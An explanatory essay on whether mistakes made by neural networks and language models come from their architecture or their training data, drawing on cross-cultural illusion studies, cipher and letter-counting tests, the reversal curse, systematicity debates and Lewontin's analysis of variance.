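Confusion about the instructions is a worry with the Müller-Lyer data, but it is hard to see how it would produce higher accuracy. The Himba did see the illusion, but more weakly. De Fockert and colleagues suggest that the Himba concentrate on local detail, perhaps because herders need to recognise individual cattle by their markings. They also considered whether language might matter, since they describe the Himba language as lacking words for geometric shapes. If the lack of words made circles and diamonds seem alike, surrounding a circle with diamonds should have weakened the illusion less for the Himba than for the English. The data did not support this. Amir and Firestone doubt that the language lacks such words, since a dictionary of it lists words for circle, square and triangle.

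Eight people per group is a small sample, but later work points the same way. Himba children in traditional surroundings saw a weaker Ebbinghaus illusion than Himba children in town. One study found a stronger illusion among villagers who had visited the town only once. Amir and Firestone point out that these villagers went for their own reasons, including their health, and were not assigned to visit. Further visits did not go with a stronger illusion, though we might expect them to if exposure were the cause.

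Scientific American also reports that a large comparison by the psychologist Michael Frank and colleagues found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion between people in the United States and China. We can infer little about the Himba from this result, because the study recruited adults online and both groups were probably used to cities, screens and schools. The Chinese participants did give more detail about the background than the Americans when describing pictures.

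One way to separate these influences is to vary only one of them within one place. Arunkumar, van Paridon and colleagues (2021) did this for reading in *Do illiterates have illusions?* They tested 161 adults in Chennai, India, ranging from people who couldn't read to people with many years of schooling, and matched the groups for social and economic status. According to Dolan (2021), in *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*, participants answered a yes-or-no question about each of 16 shape illusions and 6 colour illusions, such as whether two lines were the same length. They also saw versions without the feature that causes the illusion. Literacy had no detectable effect on the illusions.

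The same research group had found that learning to read improves people's ability to tell mirror images apart, so reading does change some aspects of vision. The null result rules out literacy as an explanation for the differences between villages and cities, at least for these kinds of illusions. It doesn't rule out physical surroundings, because everyone in the study lived around the same city. A yes-or-no answer could also miss a modest difference in illusion strength like the one de Fockert and colleagues measured.

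### Illusions in trained networks

Networks can help here because researchers control both their design and their training data. Zeman and colleagues (2013) used a model whose layers imitate the early stages of object recognition in the brain, and trained it to sort lines as long or short. It misjudged Müller-Lyer figures in the same direction as people. The training images contained no rooms, landscapes or other natural scenes, so the model can't have learned the illusion from corners or from Howe and Purves's regularities. Amir and Firestone cite this result as a sign that the illusion may come from the architecture of the visual system.

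Other illusion-like effects do depend on training images. The founders of Gestalt psychology noticed that people tend to join fragments into complete figures, as when three corners suggest a whole triangle. In *Do Neural Networks Show Gestalt Phenomena?* (2019), Been Kim and colleagues tested networks for this by comparing their internal responses to complete triangles, well-placed fragments and jumbled fragments. In networks trained on natural photographs, the response to complete triangles was closer to the response to well-placed fragments than to the response to jumbled ones. This was not true of networks with random weights or networks trained on meaningless images. So training on photographs can produce an effect that many psychologists had thought innate.

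However, "natural" photographs are not a neutral training diet. *Major urban-rural differences* lists machine training collections among heavily carpentered surroundings, because most of their pictures show the kind of streets and furniture that the urban participants live among. Kroupin and colleagues also found that their rural and urban groups differed in completing Gestalt shapes. If surroundings cause that difference, networks trained only on scenes from Himba villages should complete the shapes less readily, which would be fairly easy to test.

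Training on video can apparently lead a network to produce illusions of movement. Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained a network to predict the next frame in videos filmed from a person's point of view. When they gave it "Rotating Snakes", a still picture whose coloured wheels seem to turn, the network predicted rotation, although nobody had trained it on illusions.

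Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) repeated the experiment in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, and the original network again predicted motion. They then trained ten new copies of the same design on the same videos, and the copies varied widely in whether they reproduced the illusion. None predicted motion in grey versions of the picture, which still seem to move to people. The ten copies had the same architecture and training diet, so their differences must have come from chance events such as the random starting weights. A single network that reproduces a human illusion is therefore weak evidence about the illusion's origin, and researchers need to test many copies, just as they would test more than one person.

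## Why do language models make errors people do not?

Language models learn under stranger conditions than anyone in the illusion studies. They learn mostly from text, which is split into tokens that hide the letters, and most of their training consists of predicting the next token. If the diet explanation is right, each of these conditions should produce its own kind of mistake.

### Likely answers and common tasks

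Language models are trained by autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the words before it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained this way on internet text should lean towards probable text even in tasks where probability has no bearing on the answer.

McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", which can only be decoded to that message. They took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped in odd words to make less likely versions, and shuffled the words of those to make very unlikely ones. They then encoded the sentences and told GPT-4 which shift to undo. It decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

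Bayes' rule shows why this might happen. For a question *q* and a possible answer *a*,

P(*a* | *q*) ∝ P(*q* | *a*) · P(*a*)

A language model's choice of answer depends on how well the answer fits the question and how likely the answer is as a piece of text. In a cipher only one answer fits, so its likelihood as text shouldn't matter. But a network only estimates these quantities. If it estimates that a coded word fits "owl" with a probability of 0.9 and "own" with 0.05, but that "own" is a thousand times as likely to end the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their ...", then multiplying the two factors gives "own" a score of 50 against 0.9 for "owl". GPT-4 did write "own" where the right answer was "owl". When McCoy and colleagues put one such unlikely word in each sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the expected word more often than the correct one.

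The same thing happened in other tasks. GPT-4 put a reversed list of words back in order 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was a jumble of words.

The second prediction was that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no harder. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Accuracy | Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
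| Undo a cipher with a shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it is common on the internet. The last two rows are the most convincing. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order came up about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy differed between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but not between ascending and descending order.

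People probably find reverse alphabetical order harder too. But almost anyone who can undo a shift of 1 could also manage a shift of 2, because they have usually understood the method. However, McCoy and colleagues asked the models to answer straight away, and few people could decode a sentence without writing anything down. They claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them.

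### Newer models

OpenAI's o1 had extra training in working through problems step by step, so its results can show whether changing the objective removes the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that it removed part of it. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, and o1 joined the second letters of words as reliably as the first letters. The gap returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". o1 also still did better when the answer was likely. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers.

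Later models decode ciphers better still. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on single seven-letter words across all 25 possible shifts, with the models reasoning before they answered. OpenAI's o3-mini got 98.4% right on its highest reasoning setting, GPT-4o 79.5% and the largest Llama 3.1 model 44.2%. All the words were likely ones, so the results show progress on rare tasks but not on unlikely answers. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct test of a model's prior preferences. The model must name the shift behind a coded text that favours no shift over another, so its answer can only reflect such a preference.

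Rare tasks still cause trouble when they are hard enough. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, on a very high reasoning setting, on writing programs in obscure programming languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which have some public code, the model mostly wrote programs that ran but did the wrong thing. In Whitespace and Unlambda, which have less, almost none of its programs ran at all. This fits the diet explanation, but scarcity may not be the only cause. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, an awkward format for a model that reads tokens.

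Counting long rows of identical items is the clearest remaining failure. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings such as "a,a,a,a" of increasing length and asked how many items there were. A typical model was almost always right up to some length and almost always wrong soon after it. The median limit was 50 items, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. In the 77 models that allowed a comparison, turning reasoning on used 224 times as many tokens but left the median limit unchanged. The wrong answers were often round numbers or missed the true count by exactly 100.

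McCoy and colleagues' findings would predict the preference for round numbers, since GPT-4 counted better when the answer was a number common in web text. But they don't explain why counting breaks down so suddenly. Dai and Fan suggest that reasoning doesn't help because the items are identical, so a model that writes down "so far 40" has no way to find its place again. In six models with public weights, they found that past the limit, the early layers still carried a rough signal of the count, but the last layers no longer turned it into an exact answer. This looks more like a limit of the design than a habit learned from text, though nobody has tested this by training one of these models on long counting tasks. The comparison with people may also be unfair. Dai and Fan point out that a person with a pencil can count without limit, but someone counting 300 identical letters without pointing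 or marking would soon lose their place too.

### Letters hidden in tokens

Each token reaches a language model as an arbitrary number, so the model can learn its spelling only from text that happens to spell words out. Yet when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, both got more than 99% right. So when a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry", the usual explanation, that it can't know which letters are there, is incomplete. The model has to recall the spelling and then count the letters, and unless it reasons in writing first, it has to do both before it writes anything. A literate person has to do much the same when asked how many r's are in a word they have only heard.

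Counting seems to be a separate weakness. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy at counting letters depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and only weakly on how the tokens divided the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that a model's early layers represent the letter count and its last layers suppress it, much as Dai and Fan found for rows of identical items.

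In Halimeh and colleagues' letter-counting test, models answering without reasoning counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly 82% of the time, but the w's in "waspbewwy" only 53%. They may have memorised the answer for "raspberry", but they can't have memorised it for an invented word. They were always right when the letter didn't occur at all. Model size didn't predict accuracy, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 33% overall and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 100%. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-mini reached 96%. Halimeh and colleagues also noticed that models often listed the letters correctly in their reasoning and then gave the wrong total, an error that can't be explained by the letters being hidden from them.

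The direct test of input modality is to let a model read the letters. Some models take in text as bytes, the small units in which computers store it, with one byte for each letter of English. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compared five pairs of models, one of each pair reading tokens and the other bytes, on a benchmark of spelling tasks called CUTE:

| Task | Reading tokens | Reading bytes |
|---|---|---|
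| Does the word contain this letter? | 67–79% | 99–100% |
| Insert a letter | 17–32% | 99–100% |
| Delete a letter | 24–41% | 99–100% |
| Replace a letter | 17–32% | 99–100% |
| Swap two letters | 3–18% | 99–100% |

The change in training diet had a very large effect. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) had similar success, scoring 99.9% on both of the benchmark's spelling tasks.

Yet access to letters doesn't always help. The byte model in *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) spelled words better than a comparable token model (97.3% against 91.5%), but inserted letters correctly 7.8% of the time, against 9.6% for the token model. *Bolmo* (2025) describes token models that were converted to read bytes. A short period of further training didn't teach them which letters words contain, but they learned this when the training included exercises on the letters in words, which made up about 0.04% of the data.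 The exercises were all in English, but the models also improved on spelling tasks in other languages.

People who can see letters still have to learn to manipulate them, and children spend a good part of their first school years doing so. A model that reads bytes has access to the letters, but it is trained to predict text, and predicting ordinary text rarely requires inserting a letter into the middle of a word. The form of the input and the training data therefore both contribute to these errors.

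Rabe and colleagues also had mixed results when they changed the design to add a description of each token's letters. The change improved letter counting by 14.8%, and their largest model now answered "3" instead of "2" for "strawberry". But when asked to write a word backwards, the models still wrote it forwards, answering "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversing a word takes a procedure as well as knowledge of the letters.

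### Facts that work in only one direction

The *reversal curse* is harder to attribute to one part of the training data. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. The test uses invented celebrities so that no model can have seen the facts before. One training sentence, quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After training, a model can say what Daphne Barrington directed, but when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, it gives her name no higher a probability than a random name.

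The same pattern appears in questions about real celebrities. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but only 33% of the reversed questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" The reversal curse applies to facts a model has stored in its weights. If the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the prompt, models have no trouble with the reversed question.

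The explanation from data is that text rarely states a fact in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point to Zipf's law, the observation that a few words and names appear very often and most appear rarely. Tom Cruise appears in many kinds of sentence, but his mother appears in only a handful, usually after his name, so more text of the same kind doesn't help much. Golovneva and colleagues trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept whole. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". This gave far better results on reversed questions than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. It also gave better results on standard tests than ordinary training with the same amount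 of text.

The explanation from the objective starts from what next-token prediction rewards. For the sentence "A is B", the part of the loss that concerns the fact is

−log P(B | "A is")

Lowering the training loss on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but the loss doesn't include P(A | "B is"), which the reversed question needs. In a perfectly consistent reasoner, one probability would constrain the other through Bayes' rule, but nothing in training makes the network consistent. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces this failure, the reversal curse, partly to the training objective. A model trained to fill in blanks, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, resisted the curse better. The paper's proposed fix, which lets an existing model use context from both directions while it learns new facts, raised a Llama model's accuracy on reversed questions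 from 0% to about 70%.

A third explanation is that the errors come from the way transformers store and retrieve facts. On this account, a transformer is like a phone book, which is easy to search by name but not by number. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* offers some support. When a multiple-choice question showed both the name and the description, models could match them only if the training sentence had put the name first. So the models had stored the fact, but their recall seemed to start from names. Further training did little to remove this bias. But sentences about people usually begin with a name, so the models could also have learned the bias from their training text.

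The fixes that worked kept the transformer but changed the order of the training text or what the model could see during training. So a transformer can store a fact in both directions, but the fixes don't explain why it needs this help when people seem to need less.

People also recall things better in the order they learned them. Most of us recite the alphabet far more slowly backwards than forwards, and language learners often understand a foreign word when they read it but can't produce it. But the asymmetry is usually milder in people, and someone who remembers that Daphne Barrington directed a film can normally say who directed it. Part of the reason may be that people rehearse a fact after hearing it. They picture the director, mention the film to a friend or get asked about it, and so meet the fact in several orders. A model in ordinary training adjusts its weights and moves on to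 the next text. If that is the main difference, reverse training is a crude substitute for rehearsal, and the reversal curse comes mostly from the training diet.

A current chatbot can often avoid the reversal curse by looking up the fact on the web before it answers. The underlying problem has persisted through several generations of models, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) was still examining whether training in both directions cures it.

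### Telling human mistakes from machine mistakes

These cases all come from researchers who were looking for failures. Ciphers, letter counts and invented celebrities show where models are odd, but not how odd their mistakes are on a task that is hard for everyone. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied such a task, using puzzles from the ARC collection. As in the similar puzzles that Mitchell's group used, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

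The researchers collected wrong answers from more than a thousand people and from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, running the second at three levels of reasoning effort. For each wrong grid, a language model proposed small changes to a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers ran every altered program and kept those that reproduced the wrong grid. For instance, if the rule is to colour the rarest shape red and someone coloured the rightmost shape instead, a program that picks the rightmost shape explains the mistake.

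The method explained about half of the mistakes people made and about half of those models made, and the two groups went wrong in broadly similar ways. Both tended to settle on a rule that was simpler than the right one or that fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was using the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. GPT-OSS-120B's rules got simpler as its reasoning effort fell. LeGris and colleagues see signs that both people and machines satisfice, or accept the first answer that seems good enough.

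They then trained classifiers to guess from the altered programs whether a mistake came from a person or a machine. They scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random machine mistake as more machine-like than a random human mistake on the same puzzle. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Over all the models together, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69. The results split by accuracy:

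| Model | Puzzles solved | AUC against people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low and medium effort | 25% and 51% | 0.68–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 0.57–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58–0.61 |

People solved about 60% on a single attempt. For the two setups that beat them, the classifiers did not reliably do better than chance.

This result is surprising for anyone who expects an alien design to show in every mistake, but the test was fairly weak. The classifiers used only counts of how often each of 160 basic operations appeared in or disappeared from a program, which leaves out a great deal. The scores come from 56 puzzles that people and every model setup got wrong, with 112 to 221 explained mistakes from each source. The test also excluded the half of the mistakes that no small change to the program could explain, and these probably include the strangest ones.

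Some differences still appeared. Models added an arithmetic step that the rule didn't need in 10 to 16% of their mistakes, compared with about 5% of people's. People more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring. The format may partly explain these differences, since people painted coloured squares while the models wrote out rows of digits.

The larger difference was in which puzzles people and models got wrong. Across the 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the model setups correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Models' errors tend to resemble human ones, but often occur on puzzles that most people find easy. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models may search for rules with different inductive biases. They didn't vary anyone's training, so their study can't show whether those biases come from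 the transformer architecture or from its training data.

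## Can training alone teach networks to recombine what they know?

For about thirty years, the standard example of an error caused by a network's architecture was a failure to recombine familiar parts. A change in training has since removed much of this failure. The argument began in 1988 with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn.

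### John loves the girl

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book lacks it. They could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that.

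Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. If a mind represents "John loves the girl" by putting symbols for John, loving and the girl into a structure, it already has everything it needs to represent "the girl loves John". In the networks they describe, the unit that stands for one thought shares no parts with the unit for the other, so a network could have one and lack the other. A builder could give every network both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn say this only stipulates systematicity. They want a mechanism that explains why no minds in nature have such gaps.

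They accept that a network could behave systematically by carrying out the operations of a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits carry out a program. In that case, they argue, the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would only implement them.

### Jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Networks had to translate commands such as "jump left" into sequences of actions (turn left, jump). Simple rules generated 20,910 possible commands. When the networks trained on a random 80% of these, the best got 99.8% of the rest right.

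Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of combination, such as "run twice", but on "jump" only by itself. The design that did best overall got 0.08% of the new commands combining "jump" with other words right, and the best result from any of the 180 designs they tried was 1.2%.

Despite the same gap, the networks reached about 90% accuracy on "turn left". The action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many sequences. Adding examples also helped with "jump", but slowly. Eight combined commands raised accuracy to 38.3%, and 32 raised it to 88.4%. Someone who had learned a rule for "twice" would not need any combined examples to understand "jump twice".

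The training commands fit both a general rule for "twice" and a collection of patterns for the particular verbs that had appeared with it. The networks' inductive bias led them to learn the patterns. All of these networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command one word at a time, so the bias might have come from that design. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better on these tests but still made unsystematic errors. Lake and Baroni later tested a transformer with ordinary training, and it got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong.

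### A new language in every lesson

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in *Nature*, kept a standard transformer and changed its training. Instead of one fixed set of commands, the network practised on a stream of 100,000 small tasks, called episodes, each with its own invented language. Each episode had the same form as the test language, which Lake and Baroni kept out of the training and gave to both people and the network. This is a shortened version of it:

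| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

The network receives these lines together with a question, such as "zup fep". The examples show "zup" only on its own, as with "jump". The network has to work out from "dax fep" that "fep" means "three times" and apply that to yellow, which gives "yellow yellow yellow". A harder question is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". Here "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it, so the answer is "blue green red green".

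During training, gradient descent adjusts the weights towards the expected answers. But the words change their meanings from one episode to the next, so "dax" might be a colour in one and the word for repeating in another. Memorising word meanings therefore doesn't lower the loss for long, whereas learning to work out meanings from the examples and combine them does. During testing the weights stay fixed, so the network has to learn each new language from the examples it is given.

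Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions in such a language, then answered 10 new questions, giving exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time. The network's answers, drawn at random according to its probabilities, were right 82.4% of the time. On questions whose answers were longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. When the network always gave its most probable answer, its best training run made no mistakes. The same architecture, trained in the ordinary way on the 14 instructions, got every question wrong in all ten runs.

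The network also made some human-like errors. People sometimes treated every word as a colour, so that each word produced one circle. This accounted for 24.4% of their errors and 56.3% of the network's. People also got the order wrong around "kiki" by keeping the colours in the order of the words, and the network did this less often. But Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make both kinds of mistake, by putting them in place of the correct answer in a fifth of the training questions. They chose that share to match people's error rate. A network trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. The resemblance shows that a transformer can learn to make human-like errors when its training data includes them.

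Lake and Baroni also applied the method to the older commands, shuffling the meanings of words such as "jump" and "walk" between episodes. Errors on the "jump" test fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. The shuffling makes the test easier in one respect, because training now includes the phrase "jump twice", usually with some other meaning, but the network still has to learn the real meaning of "jump" from a single example.

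Training of this kind didn't help the network with commands that required longer action sequences than those in training. It got all of them wrong, and it also failed completely on three types of new sentence structure in a second benchmark.

### Nine times is too many

Two groups have since tested the 2023 networks more harshly. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, looked at the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network during training. Of these, 179 used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, if we ignore which word stood for which colour or rule. So a network could have done well on most of the languages by recognising familiar sets of rules. The network still had trouble with some languages, and on the worst it answered only 41% of questions correctly.

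In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) gave the network 100 new instructions built from the rules that people had learned, and tried every assignment of words to colours. It got 51 of the instructions right every time and 25 wrong every time. On the other 24, success depended on which words stood for which colours. It got one instruction right 62% of the time when the word seen only on its own meant green, but 16% of the time when that word meant yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples reduced the difference but did not remove it.

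They also changed the rule that repeats a colour three times. The network could learn rules that produced the colour two to eight times, though its accuracy fell as the number rose. It couldn't learn to produce the colour just one time or nine times. All the rules in its training had produced answers of two to eight colours. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though its training had included lengths three and five.

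Nobody has tested people on these harder instructions, as Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge, but it is hard to imagine an adult who can repeat a word three or five times but not four. A defender of the diet explanation can point out that each failure involves a case missing from the training. Lake and Baroni themselves said that the method works only when a new language resembles the training ones. But people seem to handle such cases without practice, while this network, like the earlier ones, needed examples of them.

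Far broader training might close the gaps. Goodale and Mascarenhas doubt it, noting that GPT-4 got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. But GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of training on current models.

### Lining up the digits

The networks failed on longer sequences in both the 2017 and 2023 experiments, and length has also been the main difficulty in adding long numbers. Some of the largest gains on long addition came from changing the architecture.

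People add long numbers by writing them in columns, units under units and tens under tens. A transformer receives the digits in a row, each with a *position encoding*, a set of numbers that marks its place. If the program counts places from left to right, the second number in "1234+1234=" starts at place 6. With longer numbers it starts later, so the network can't learn one fixed distance between digits in the same column.

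McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, wrote numbers backwards, units first, and marked each digit with its position in its own number, so all units digits had the same marker, as did all tens digits. After one day of training on one graphics processor, on numbers of up to 20 digits, small transformers could add 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Some could also add 120-digit numbers, six times the training length; the previous best was two and a half times. Reusing the same layers in a loop, and feeding the original input back in at every step, raised accuracy on numbers longer than those in training from 92.9% to 99.1%.

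Training also contributed to this. A marker that never occurs in training is useless afterwards, so McLeish and colleagues started the count at a random number between 1 and 100 in each training batch. This let the network practise with high markers while adding short numbers.

Others have supplied the missing information in the text by putting a letter in front of each digit, so that 576 + 361 = 937, with each number written backwards, becomes "a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9". The letters helped transformers a great deal, but they double the length of the answer. The results also depend heavily on chance. McLeish and colleagues cite an experiment with networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Their accuracy ranged from nearly perfect on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit ones.

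The better markers helped with only some kinds of longer input. On a sorting task, they beat a strong rival encoding when the numbers were longer than in training (68.6% correct against 55.3%) but did worse when the lists were longer (9.7% against 21.4%). The markers make it easy to line up digits, which sorting a longer list doesn't particularly require.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it changed only the position encoding of a small transformer and kept the training the same. The task was to copy the item three places back, and training covered sequences of up to 16 items. At length 48, the transformer was still perfect with an encoding that expresses how far apart two items are, but it got 37% of the items right with a separate learned marker for every place. With the learned markers, it copied correctly within the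 first 16 places and guessed after that. Here the architecture determined whether the network made the error.

Researchers can also change the training while keeping the same type of position encoding. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) trains networks on random fractional positions instead of whole numbers. In one example from the paper, a sum with an 11-digit answer, the ordinary network got the first six digits right and the network trained on random positions got the first eight. Both then began repeating fives.

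In simple cases, researchers can even calculate the effect of an encoding in advance. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) defines a score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the encoding and the task, and proves that a score of 1 guarantees correct answers on longer inputs. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because the ability follows from the design rather than from a lucky training run. But the proof covers only a single attention head, one of the many units a transformer uses to relate parts of its input to each other.

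### Did training build the missing structure?

As with texture, success after retraining shows that the architecture doesn't make the error unavoidable. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this, because they had allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, and they could say that Lake and Baroni's training built one. Some evidence supports that reply. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) identified the parts of a small transformer that work out how to combine familiar pieces. They confirmed the finding by disabling those parts, described what the parts do as something like a program, and steered the network's answers predictably by editing the activity inside them. If Lake and Baroni's 2023 network works in a similar way, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about the kind of structure that recombining requires, and learning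 can produce it.

The abstract of *Systematicity redux* presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma: a network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing structured symbols is no alternative to the symbol theory. This matters for theories of the mind, but much less for the origin of errors, because the two debates define "architecture" differently. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean the basic operations of a working mind, whereas in the dispute over machine errors the word means what the builders fix before training. A learned circuit can therefore count as architecture in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense even though it is a product of the training diet.

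Goodale and Mascarenhas object that a network's good performance doesn't explain why it performs well. Suppose a language has only four sentences, and every speaker knows all four. A mind could store them as a list, but the list wouldn't explain why no speaker ever knows just three. Lake and Baroni do have the beginnings of an explanation, because their training penalises a network in episode after episode if it lacks a general procedure. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn said that nobody had proposed any mechanism of this kind except symbols. But the training only penalises failures on what the episodes cover, which is why the network could repeat a colour eight times but not nine. Woydt and colleagues argue that a single systematic network wouldn't contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. Lake and Baroni's 2023 method doesn't yet do that.

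It is also unclear where people get the ability. Lake and Baroni don't think children train on anything like 100,000 invented languages, but they point out that children aren't born able to combine words as adults do, and that people need years of schooling for mathematics and logic. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that even animals without language are systematic. They doubted that any animal could learn to pick the picture with a square larger than a triangle but never learn the reverse. If they are right, practice with language can't be the original source of the ability, though practice in seeing and moving might be.

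## Can architecture and training diet be separated at all?

If a learned circuit can count as architecture for Fodor and Pylyshyn and as a product of training diet for anyone tracing the origin of an error, the problem may be the categories themselves. Every network error depends on both the network's design and its training diet. Biologists had the same difficulty decades ago when they argued about genes and upbringing.

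### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin described this difficulty in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his surroundings. When causes interact, we can't assign each one a fixed share of the outcome.

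Researchers often ask about differences instead. They measure many individuals and work out how much of the variation goes with each cause. Statisticians call this analysis of variance. Applied to networks, it splits each network's distance from the average error rate into parts:

error − average = architecture effect + diet effect + interaction + chance

The architecture effect is how far a design's error rate, averaged over all the diets in the study, lies from the overall average. The diet effect is how far a diet's error rate, averaged over all the designs, lies from that same average. The interaction is any difference, apart from chance, between the error rate of a particular design and diet together and the rate we would get by adding their two effects to the overall average.

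An invented example shows what can go wrong. Two networks each train on two diets, with these error rates:

| | Diet 1 | Diet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40% | 10% |
| Network B | 12% | 9% |

Switching from network A to network B reduces error by 28 points on diet 1 but by only one point on diet 2. Switching from diet 1 to diet 2 reduces error by 30 points for network A but by only three for network B. Making both switches, from network A on diet 1 to network B on diet 2, reduces error by 31 points. Crediting each switch with the reduction it achieves alone, starting from network A on diet 1, would therefore give a total of 58 points for an improvement of 31.

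Analysis of variance seems to avoid this. The four error rates average 17.75%. Network A averages 7.25 points above that and diet 1 averages 8.25 points above it, so if the two effects added, A trained on diet 1 would err 33.25% of the time. It actually errs 40% of the time, and the extra 6.75 points are the interaction. Squaring the three effects and dividing each square by their total attributes about 32% of the variation to architecture, 41% to diet and 27% to the interaction.

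But these shares depend on which networks happen to be in the study:

| Networks in the study | Architecture | Diet | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally often | 32% | 41% | 27% |
| Nine in ten are network B | 44% | 19% | 38% |
| Nine in ten train on diet 2 | 8% | 55% | 37% |

The four error rates are the same in every row, and only the mixture changes. Yet architecture goes from the smaller cause to the larger one, and then accounts for almost nothing. Lewontin calls such an analysis local because it describes one population at one time, not how the causes work.

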